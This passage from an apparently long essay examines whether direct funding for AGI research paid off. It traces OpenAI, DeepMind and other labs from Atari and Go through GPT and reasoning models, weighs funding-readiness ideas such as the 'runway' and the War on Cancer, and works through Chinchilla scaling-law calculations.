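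OpenAI's founders had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted a bigger number so that they wouldn't sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. OpenAI (2024) reports that as a non-profit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, and that July Microsoft invested $1 billion, which OpenAI (2019) described as support for building AGI.

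Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They talked more about making AI reliable and steerable than about AGI, but they announced their first $124 million as money for "general AI systems", so it counts as direct funding. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led that round. He had also donated to OpenAI, and in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* he puts his fund's eventual stake in DeepMind at about 1 per cent. Tallinn and Musk both feared what AI might do, so some of the early money for AGI came from people who wanted to influence how it arrived rather than speed it up.

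### Atari and Go

In December 2013, DeepMind showed an audience at a machine-learning conference its program playing Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The program had to learn what the controls did from the last few frames of the screen and the score, without being given the rules.

The program used a convolutional network to estimate a number, Q, for each possible move. Q is the total reward the player can expect after making that move, with later rewards counting for a little less. Training pushes each estimate towards

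r + γ × (the highest Q available at the next step),

where r is the reward just received and γ is the discount on the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that knocking out a brick earns 1 point, γ is 0.9 and the best next move has a Q of 5. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and a network that had estimated 4 would raise its estimate slightly. Over millions of frames, the value of a good position spreads back to the moves that lead there.

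DeepMind borrowed almost every part of its Atari-playing program. Christopher Watkins had described Q-learning in a Cambridge thesis in 1989, and Long-Ji Lin at Carnegie Mellon had worked out how to store old experiences and reuse them in training. Researchers at the University of Alberta had built the Atari test software. DeepMind's contribution was to make the combination work, which was difficult because training a large network this way tended to be unstable. Using the same design and settings for every game, its program beat earlier programs at six of seven games and an expert human at three.

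AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, was also mostly a new combination of existing methods. Go programs had improved a lot since 2006 through Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising lines of play and tallies how they turn out. DeepMind added one neural network that suggested moves, trained on about 30 million positions from human games, and another that estimated who was winning. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

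Being sold to Google helped DeepMind build AlphaGo. According to an estimate in a 2017 OpenAI email, DeepMind rented 5,000 GPUs for the project from Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory. Facebook was also applying neural networks to Go at the time, so DeepMind probably brought AlphaGo's result forward by a few years at most.

DeepMind's work also contributed to biology through AlphaFold, a program that Nobel Prize Dialogue's *Demis Hassabis* describes as a heralded solution to the 50-year-old challenge of protein folding. For someone who wanted only AGI, the more useful contribution was probably evidence that reinforcement learning could go beyond human examples when a program could check whether it had won.

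### OpenAI's bets on games and robots

OpenAI's first plans resembled DeepMind's. In June 2016, OpenAI set out to build a household robot, an agent that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language, and a single agent that could play many games (OpenAI, 2016). The founders expected the language agent to need new learning algorithms.

Emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its dispute with Musk show how its plan changed. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote that AI mainly lacked key ideas and that big clusters of computers mattered less. OpenAI then started training programs to play the video game Dota 2, and found that it needed far more compute than it had imagined. By June 2017 Sutskever thought 95 per cent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would require up to $12 million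 in capital spending.

He called self-play a key path to AGI. When programs of similar ability compete, each faces an opponent of about the right difficulty and must keep improving to win. In July he predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AI would prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and convincing chatbots would exist. Three years later only the chatbots were close, and they came from an approach he barely mentioned in his email.

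In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another founder, again described self-play as the credible path. His list of ten major achievements from the previous five years omitted the transformer, which was then seven months old. OpenAI blacked out parts of the emails, so they may understate its interest in language. Still, they are strong evidence for step 2 of the argument against direct funding, that nobody could have said which work would matter. Some of the best-informed people in the field had every reason to tell a major donor about their most promising project, but they wrote mostly about a different one.

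The bets had some success by their own standards. OpenAI's Dota team beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. That October, the company showed a robot hand that could unscramble a Rubik's Cube after practising in simulation for the equivalent of 13,000 years. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* reports that the hand succeeded only 20 to 60 per cent of the time. A year later OpenAI gave up robotics. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, said the team had too little data, and that pretraining, in which a model first learns general features from existing material, produced "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'".

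Zaremba still believed in the robotics team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued with it. This is a point in favour of funding AGI instead of something more specific, because OpenAI could drop its robot and keep its mission, while DARPA's contractor had to keep preparing its vehicle for the next demonstration. The vagueness of the goal saved money in this case, although Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise AGI as too vague a goal to hold anyone to.

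Some of the earlier work was useful later. In 2017 OpenAI published PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm it had tested on simulated robots and Atari games. It later used PPO for Dota, for the robot hand and for training language models to follow instructions.

### The sentiment neuron

A much cheaper project that overlapped with most of this work turned out to matter more. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) tested whether a program could learn to recognise sentiment (whether a text is favourable or not) without labelled training data.

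The researchers trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews, with the sole task of predicting the next character. This kind of network reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it, in this case 4,096 numbers. They then used a small set of labelled reviews to fit a simple classifier to the summary, with a penalty that discouraged the classifier from using more of the numbers than it needed.

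The classifier needed surprisingly few of the 4,096 units. The researchers found a single unit that tracked sentiment, and it alone classified film reviews correctly 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent for all the units together. On a standard test of film-review sentences, all the units together scored 91.8 per cent, while the previous best, a combination of 30 models, had scored 90.2. When the researchers fixed the sentiment unit at its positive value and had the network write, it produced positive reviews, including one that began "Best hammock ever!"

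The result was only partly an accident. Sutskever had already named learning from unlabelled data as one of the problems on the way to human-level AI, and Radford and colleagues had chosen sentiment as their target and Amazon reviews as suitable material. But they were surprised to find sentiment represented in a single, readable neuron. In OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), they guessed that large networks trained to predict what comes next would often produce similar results. This is fairly intuitive, since it is easier to predict the rest of a review if you know whether the customer is happy.

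On its own, the experiment didn't look like a way to reach AGI. The network did poorly on text unlike product reviews, and it seemed to lose information from the beginnings of long documents. On a large set of Yelp reviews, it was slightly less accurate than a simple program that counted short phrases. Training took a month on four GPUs, less than 1% of those OpenAI had that summer. An outside funder choosing among OpenAI's projects in 2017 would probably have picked the Dota project.

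### From the neuron to GPT-3

In June 2018, OpenAI presented the first GPT as a continuation of the sentiment work. GPT used a transformer, which handles long passages better than the earlier recurrent network, and it learned from several thousand books instead of the Amazon reviews. After it had learned to predict text, researchers trained it briefly on each of various tasks. It beat the previous best on 12 of the 15 listed measures, though not on sentiment analysis. On a test of choosing the right ending to a short story, the best score rose from 77.6 to 86.5.

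The general method wasn't new either. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google had shown in 2015 that a network classified text better if it was first trained on unlabelled text, and two other groups published stronger versions of the idea early in 2018. OpenAI's contribution was to use a transformer and to show that almost the same model and settings worked for very different tasks.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 GPT-2 paper, dropped the separate training for each task. It tested models of several sizes on reading comprehension, translation, summarization and question answering without training them specifically for any of these tasks. GPT-3 could learn many tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

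| Model | Year | Main training text | Weights | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment model | 2017 | 82 million Amazon reviews | About 80 million | 4 GPUs for a month |
| GPT | 2018 | A few thousand books | About 117 million | 8 GPUs for a month |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 8 million web pages | 1.5 billion | Not published |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Mostly web pages | 175 billion | Nearly 4,000 times as much calculation as GPT |

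Money hardly mattered for the first two models in the table. OpenAI's figures imply that training GPT took about 8 × 10¹⁹ calculations, less than four times what Google had used for its large English–German transformer and a thirteenth of what Google's older system had used to learn French. A university could have afforded that, but few organisations without a large backer could have trained GPT-3. Direct funding seems to have made its biggest difference at this stage, after cheap experiments had shown what to scale up.

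### Human feedback and reasoning

A model that only predicts text will often continue a question with more questions. Training from human feedback makes it answer instead. People compare two of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r, so that

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)].

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 88 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

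The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula for scoring items from pairwise comparisons in 1952, and academics had trained simpler programs on human judgements for years. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind combined these ideas with deep networks and used about 900 comparisons from a person to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Their main interest was safety, because it is hard to specify a goal for an AI without leaving something out. Five years later OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The same approach made ChatGPT usable by the general public. Anthropic extended it by having a model criticise and compare answers according to written principles, which requires fewer human judgements.

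Research on making AI safe turned out to be one of the most commercially valuable things these companies did. This spillover happened inside the companies, so AGI funders benefited without having to look for it in another field.

Reasoning models came next. In 2022 researchers at Google reported that language models solved more problems if they wrote out intermediate steps. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make such steps more effective in o1, released in September 2024, by rewarding the model for reaching good answers. On a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. The idea of rewarding success that a program can check goes back to the work on Atari games and Go, so the bets on those games may have contributed to AGI, though some years later than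 planned.

OpenAI did not publish the details. Within about four months, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, had released a comparable model and described how the model was trained. That suggests OpenAI's lead was short, although knowing that a method works makes it much easier to reproduce. DeepSeek also says it is aiming at AGI, so its model doesn't show what would have happened without direct funding.

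### Other AGI projects, and Google

Several organisations with the same aim had much less effect. Ben Goertzel followed his company Novamente with OpenCog, an open-source project that combined probabilistic logic, evolving programs and other methods around a shared store of knowledge. Jeff Hawkins, who had created the PalmPilot handheld computer, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to build software based on a theory of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. The software had modest uses, such as detecting unusual activity in computer systems. Dileep George, another Numenta co-founder, co-founded Vicarious in 2010. Its brain-inspired program could read the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, and it needed far fewer examples than a standard neural network. But the company turned to industrial robots, and Alphabet, Google's parent, bought it in 2022.

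Unlike OpenCog, which was always short of money, Vicarious raised more than $100 million from investors including Thiel and Musk. That is not far from what OpenAI received as a non-profit. Vicarious and OpenAI both aimed at AGI and hired very able people, but their results were very different.

| Organisation | Was AGI its aim? | Resources | Main approach | Contribution to today's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
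| OpenAI | Yes | About 600 GPUs in 2017, vastly more after 2019 | Games and robots, then language models | Very large |
| DeepMind | Yes | Google's, from 2014 | Reinforcement learning | Large, but not the first big language models |
| Google Brain | No | About 100,000 GPUs in 2017, by OpenAI's estimate | Neural networks for many uses | Very large, including the transformer |
| Vicarious | Yes | More than $100 million | Vision models based on the brain | Little |
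| Numenta | Yes | Modest | A theory of the neocortex | Little |
| OpenCog | Yes | Very modest | Logic combined with other methods | Little |

Google Brain is the hardest case to explain if either the aim of building AGI or the money made the difference. Its researchers invented the transformer and had well over a hundred times as many GPUs as OpenAI. In 2019 Google trained a language model with 11 billion weights, several times the size of GPT-2. But GPT-3 was 16 times larger than Google's model, and Google didn't release its own early chatbots to the public. Google had a profitable search engine and a reputation to protect, much as IBM had an older database to protect when Codd invented a better one. It also had many other good projects that needed the same computers.

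DeepMind aimed to build AGI and had the people and access to Google's computers, but according to the LessWrong review, it underestimated the benefits of scale around 2019 and fell behind for a while. According to the publisher's description of Mallaby (2026), *The infinity machine*, DeepMind never saw language models as the only path to AGI, and ChatGPT took it by surprise.

OpenAI had a particular judgement about method, which a few of its researchers reached after a cheap experiment and its managers were prepared to back with most of the company's money. The aim of building AGI probably helped, because it gives a company a reason to care whether one model can do everything. A team that wants better translation can stop when the translations are good.

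Aiming for AGI also helped with recruitment. Early in 2016 OpenAI was offering new researchers $175,000 a year plus a bonus. Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher, was getting $165,000 and another $600,000 in stock at Google, and Brockman told Musk that Facebook had verbally offered Zaremba about $1.25 million a year. Goodfellow and Zaremba joined OpenAI anyway. The founders believed the mission was what they had to offer. If so, direct funding let OpenAI hire researchers for less than they could earn elsewhere, which a grant for ordinary machine learning might not have done. But these people would otherwise have done similar research somewhere else, and Goodfellow was back at Google by January 2018. Some of the money also went on a bidding war. On the day of the launch Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his staff huge counteroffers, and OpenAI raised everybody's salary by $100,000.

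Without OpenAI, Google would probably have built something like GPT-3 within two or three years, though it might not have released it as a product. This is a guess, because Google might have taken longer without GPT-3's evidence that scaling worked. For a funder who wanted AGI sooner, even a two-year gain would be a good return on around $135 million in donations and Microsoft's first $1 billion.

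A funder didn't need to know in advance that OpenAI would succeed. Peter Thiel backed DeepMind, Vicarious and OpenAI. Anyone who had put equal sums into all three would have wasted the third that went to Vicarious, but the rest would have supported two of the laboratories that mattered most. This is a better record than we would expect if AGI projects were all dead ends. However, the sample favors successes, because dozens of smaller AGI projects attracted no famous investors and left little trace.

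### Where the models stand in late 2026

By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale (Epoch AI, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation introduced *ARC-AGI-3*, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, in March 2026. At the time, people could solve all of it and the best models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026).

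The models now do original work in mathematics. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, May 2026, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*). In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, November 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Sutskever's forecast about unproven theorems came true about six years later than he predicted.

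The models are still uneven. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked them to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Sarah Wang (November 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than chance.

Whether all this amounts to AGI depends on which tasks count and what kind of success is required. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) sets out several rival answers. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, would ask whether employers would unknowingly hire the AI for jobs that make up half the economy by pay. The researcher François Chollet puts more weight on how efficiently a system learns something new than on what it can already do, since developers can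 get high scores with enough training data. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence about learning efficiency because the environments were meant to be unfamiliar, though developers had eight months to prepare for that kind of puzzle.

Current systems appear to be worse than people at choosing between research proposals, which would rule them out as AGI if AGI has to match people at every cognitive task. By Norvig's lower standard, AGI arrived some time ago. Either way, someone who in 2015 wanted systems that could do most kinds of intellectual work could hardly say that OpenAI's donors had wasted their money.

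### AGI as a way to raise money

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) takes a much less favourable view in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. He argues that AGI works as "deep hype", a promise to transform civilisation at some vague future date. Because nobody can check such a promise now, it attracts investment for longer than ordinary hype would. A company that promises AGI can change its plans after a disappointment and keep its investors, whereas a company that promises better insulin can be judged on whether it delivers. He thinks this serves venture capitalists and weakens democratic control over technology.

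The emails partly support him. Musk chose the $1 billion figure for how it would sound, and wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talent. In 2018 Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could persuade reputable people that AGI might come within ten years, and that such people had a "very large appetite" for investing. Fletcher and Khan add that vendors' definitions of AGI are political instruments. They point out that when a contract depends on whether AGI has arrived, as OpenAI's with Microsoft did, the companies may gain by leaving the answer unclear.

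But some of the promises could be checked. Sutskever gave dates for several of his and got most of them wrong. The flexibility that Belsunces Gonçalves objects to also let OpenAI switch from robots to language models. His description of AGI as technically infeasible was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now.

Hype and effectiveness are compatible. If the word "AGI" persuaded investors to pay for computers, and the computers made the models better, then the hype was part of how direct funding worked. His argument would weaken the case for direct funding more if AGI had been only a label, and OpenAI would have done the same research while calling itself a language software company. Its success would then be evidence for funding good machine learning in general. Two facts count against this. OpenAI closed its robotics team, and Zaremba gave the goal of AGI as the reason. Richer companies without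 that goal also failed to train GPT-3 first.

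## When a problem is ready for concentrated money

OpenAI needed large sums only after cheap experiments had shown what to scale up, while DARPA invested heavily in expert systems before anyone knew whether they would scale. A funder who could tell in advance which situation it was in would waste much less money.

### Surface area and the runway

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, use "surface area" to mean how far people can divide a problem into well-defined parts and work on them all at once. A pregnancy has almost none, because nine women can't produce a baby in one month.

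A rough formula shows why this matters so much for money. If a project contains s years of work that has to happen in order, and p years of work that any number of teams can share, then m teams will finish in

s + p/m years.

Suppose a project would take one team 100 years. If 90 of those years of work can be divided among teams, ten teams will need 10 + 90/10 = 19 years. If only 20 can be divided, ten teams will need 82 years, and a thousand teams will still need just over 80. Basic research helps by turning work that has to be done in order into work that teams can divide.

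A problem is on the "runway" when it has enough surface area for a massively funded engineering project to solve it within several years. Levin and Maas are thinking of projects like the Manhattan Project, which took about three and a half years to build an atomic bomb, and Apollo, which took eight to reach the moon. At its peak, each cost about 0.4 per cent of US GDP, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year in 2020.

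Timing mattered as well as money. Levin and Maas argue that if the United States had spent 4 or even 40 per cent of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still wouldn't have had a bomb by 1935. Physicists could list the jobs involved, such as enriching uranium or shaping explosives, by 1942 but not in 1932, because they didn't discover fission until the end of 1938. More money might have brought the discovery forward a little, since Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had split uranium in 1934 without realising it, but a bomb by 1935 would still have been very unlikely.

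Other large projects fit the same pattern. *Moonshot Science* (Casadevall and Fang, 2016) points out that Apollo relied on Newton's physics and wartime German rocketry, and that biologists knew the structure of DNA and had several ways to sequence it before the Human Genome Project began. That project cost the equivalent of about $400 million a year, a two-hundredth of the Apollo-sized budget, so a problem that is ready for concentrated money doesn't always need a vast sum.

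### Three scenarios for AGI

Levin and Maas thought it most likely that AGI research would have a runway, a stage at which concentrated money would be effective, but that the field hadn't reached it yet because important parts of intelligence were still poorly understood. If so, more money for existing methods would achieve little until basic research had improved that understanding.

They also considered that the field might already have been on the runway in 2020, meaning that a program like GPT-3 needed only more weights, data and computing power to reach AGI, whether "at the level of GPT-5 or GPT-12". In that case, a rich government could have overtaken OpenAI just by spending more.

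In Levin and Maas's remaining scenario, there is no runway. Progress continues at its usual pace until one unexpected discovery, perhaps in mathematics or neuroscience, lets people build AGI cheaply from what they already have. This scenario best supports the argument against funding AGI directly. Levin and Maas thought it would be surprising, because the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the big physics experiments all needed large-scale engineering to finish. But those examples were all famous engineering projects to begin with, and a list of famous discoveries would give a different impression.

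### The signals missing in 2020

Levin and Maas based their judgement partly on how well-informed people were behaving. If a laboratory could show that AGI was within reach, they reasoned, somebody would be paying for it. Most of what they looked for and failed to find has since appeared:

| Missing in 2020 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A leading laboratory with a full engineering plan for AGI | Partly present: Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but no laboratory has published a full plan |
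| An AI laboratory with several billion dollars a year | Present: OpenAI and Anthropic both passed this level |
| Rich technology companies investing far more in AI | Present: Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta each spend tens of billions of dollars a year, largely on data centres |
| A government sprint towards AGI, or credible rumours of a secret one | Apparently still missing, though people have proposed such a project |

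Private spending has grown more than Levin and Maas thought possible. They expected that companies couldn't afford a project on the scale of Apollo. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. That would average $125 billion a year, or about 0.4 per cent of US GDP, the same share as Apollo at its peak. Stargate isn't quite a private Manhattan Project, because it is only a plan and many of the computers would serve paying customers instead of research.

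Levin and Maas suggested watching for a sudden turn towards nationalism in AI policy. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a government might do this for ordinary military reasons without believing that AGI is close.

Their other signs concern the research itself, and AGI research meets them only in part. They wanted a list of sub-problems that would add up to AGI if researchers solved them all. No such list exists, partly because people still disagree about what AGI is. They wanted several approaches to each obstacle, so that one failure wouldn't stop everything. Many laboratories now work in parallel, but nearly all of them build on the transformer and could fail for the same reason. They also wanted fast feedback. Researchers have this in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but not in tasks such as choosing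 between research proposals, at which current models are still poor.

Finally, they wanted evidence that progress depended on things money can buy, and a "production function", which estimates how much performance a given amount of compute or data would produce. AI research has improved most on these two since 2020.

### Small sums at an early stage

DARPA usually funds technologies long before anyone has a complete plan, which seems to contradict the runway idea. Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney describe this "ARPA model" in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018), which *ARPA and SCI* quotes. They say its two main elements are a flexible organisation and programme directors with the authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively. They think the model suits mission-oriented research on "nascent S-curves within an inefficient innovation system".

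An S-curve describes a technology that improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it reaches its limits. The technology is "nascent" before the quick part begins. The innovation system is inefficient when good ideas go unfunded for reasons other than their quality. For example, IBM invented RISC processors but was afraid they would hurt its mainframe sales.

The ARPA model and the runway are compatible because they involve very different amounts of money. Strategic Computing was big by DARPA's standards, but it cost about $100 million a year, while an Apollo-sized effort in 2020 would have cost 800 times that. A programme director with a small budget can try several versions of an idea, bring the researchers together once or twice a year to criticise each other's work, and drop whatever isn't working, which is much harder when a project employs 100,000 people.

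The model still relies on somebody recognising that a technology is near the bottom of an S-curve, when it looks much like one that will never improve. In 1983 DARPA's managers thought expert systems were about to take off.

### The War on Cancer

The United States had already made a similar mistake about whether cancer was ready for concentrated money. In 1970 Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research for decades, helped persuade the Senate to set up a panel on conquering cancer. According to *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977), the panel reported that advances in basic science over the previous decade had opened up far more promising areas for intensive research than ever before.

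In *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*, President Nixon (1971) agreed, saying cancer research might be the field best placed to benefit from "a great infusion of resources". He asked for an extra $100 million a year, which would bring the total to about $332 million, and wanted to apply the management skills used to split the atom and reach the moon. He had reasonable evidence, since scientists had found more than 110 viruses and over 1,000 chemicals that caused cancer in animals, and had learned to prevent some cancers. He also warned that medical research was notoriously unpredictable and that results might take a long time.

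Many scientists thought the comparison with Apollo was wrong. In TIME's *The Politics of Cancer*, the biologist Sol Spiegelman said that trying to cure cancer then might be like trying to land on the moon without knowing Newton's laws. Physicists had understood fission before they set out to build a bomb, but biologists had no comparable theory of cancer. Rettig writes that the National Institutes of Health and most biomedical scientists opposed the legislation. Congress passed it by huge majorities anyway, and Nixon signed it in December 1971.

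No general cure followed. By 1977 Benno Schmidt, who had chaired the Senate's panel, was asking for patience and steady support, as *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey* recounts. Half a century after the act, cancer was still the second most common cause of death in the United States, according to *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?*

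The money did achieve a lot. *Genome Chaos, Information Creation, and Cancer Emergence* credits the act with greatly expanding basic research, and lists successes including the leukaemia drug imatinib, a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer, and immunotherapy. Casadevall and Fang add that earlier spending on cancer helped scientists make rapid progress against HIV. AZT, the first HIV drug, was originally developed to treat cancer, but chemists first made it in 1964, before the War on Cancer began.

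Thousands of laboratories could study different tumours, genes and drugs at the same time. But nobody knew which results would together make a cure, so solving more of these sub-problems didn't bring a cure predictably closer. AGI research has the same difficulty if AGI requires something that no current sub-problem covers.

The War on Cancer is weaker evidence about Apollo-sized spending than people often assume. Nixon's $332 million was about 0.03 per cent of GDP, less than a tenth of Apollo's share at its peak. An optimist could say that the country never tried spending on Apollo's scale against cancer. Spiegelman would presumably have replied that nobody knew what to spend that much money on.

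### Scaling laws

AI researchers found a partial production function in scaling laws. These are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's error falls predictably as the model grows. They recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

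Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this advice was wasteful. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and concluded that developers should increase model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. Part of the disagreement came from how Kaplan's team adjusted the weights. Developers make smaller adjustments as training goes on, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for these reductions in every run, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

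To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights instead of 280 billion, but learned from 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and was cheaper to run.

They summarised their experiments in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the model's average error in predicting the next token. For each token, the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30.
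- N is the number of weights in the model.
- D is the number of tokens in its training text.
- E is the error that would remain for a perfect predictor, because even someone who knew everything about English couldn't always guess the next word.
- A and α describe the extra error from having a limited number of weights. A sets its size, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
- B and β do the same for a limited amount of training text.

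Compute, C, is roughly 6ND calculations. For each token, the program does about two calculations per weight to make its prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to change the weights.

### What ten times the compute buys

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With Chinchilla's 70 billion weights (N) and 1.4 trillion tokens (D), A/N^α is 0.0815 and B/D^β is 0.0752. The predicted error is therefore 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739.

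A developer with ten times the compute should multiply both N and D by about √10, or 3.16. The table repeats the calculation for that case and for a hundred times the compute:

| Compute | Weights | Tokens | Error from limited size | Error from limited text | Total predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Ten times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 1.9211 |
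| A hundred times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the total error by only 2.7 per cent, but most of that total is E, which no amount of money can remove. The part above E falls by a third, and halving it would take about 50 times the compute. The gain in probability also looks small, since the model's typical probability for the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent.

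The same formula gives Gopher an error of about 2.000. Chinchilla's better balance between weights and text therefore reduced error nearly half as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, and the only cost was that of the experiments. Developers who followed the earlier advice had been training models that were too big. So even when money can buy progress, research into how to spend it can be very valuable.

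*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from the formula that the best ratio of tokens to weights, D/N, should change in proportion to C^((α − β)/(α + β)), where C is compute. When α and β are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero, so the ratio hardly changes. With the corrected constants, ten times the compute lowers the best ratio by only about 6 per cent, so multiplying both weights and tokens by √10 is a good approximation.

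### The correction

The original constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph in the 2022 paper and found that these constants fitted the points badly. One reason was rounding, since the original team's files gave β as 0.2849. The other was that the fitting program had stopped too early, because the original team had averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The team later confirmed this.

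The mistake affected practical advice. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per weight, although Chinchilla itself was trained on 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, in line with the other two methods Hoffmann and colleagues used. With the original unrounded values, the tenfold increase in the example would have lowered the error by 0.067 instead of 0.053, so the correction reduces the estimated benefit of extra compute by about a fifth.

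Besiroglu and colleagues also showed that the 2022 paper had greatly overstated its precision. Its narrowest confidence intervals would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed from the published graph that one interval should have been more than forty times wider. Equal scaling of weights and text still holds after the correction, but the constants are still uncertain, and the standard error for B is more than half the size of B.

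*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula described the original data well, but its predictions became less accurate as the gap in compute between the known runs and the new one increased. So someone planning to spend a hundred times more than anyone has before can't treat the predicted error as a guarantee.

### Why lower error is not general intelligence

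Lower prediction error matters to an AGI funder only if it makes the model better at tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results on 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On others, performance was erratic, showed no trend, got worse as prediction error fell, or stayed flat and then jumped.

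Steady progress in prediction might produce a sudden jump in success on problems with many steps. If a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right 80 per cent of the time, it will solve the whole problem about 1 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it will succeed 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 82 per cent. The average error also treats every token alike, so a model can lower it by getting slightly better at thousands of routine words without getting any better at the one difficult step in a proof.

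Scaling can still be useful despite these results. Lourie and colleagues found that one task with an irregular trend in one set of experiments had a clean trend in another, so some irregularity may come from how researchers run the test. They also think better methods could solve some of these problems. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if their prediction error is the same. But researchers can't tell from this alone what those abilities will be.

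Training after the prediction stage makes ability even harder to predict from compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows compute closely in controlled experiments, but that later training can make models with similar compute perform very differently. OpenAI's o1 got its mathematical ability largely from reinforcement learning, which the 2022 formula leaves out. Funders could therefore use scaling laws to estimate the cost of lowering prediction error, but could estimate only roughly how much ability that money would buy, and could not estimate the cost of AGI.

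### The Bitter Lesson

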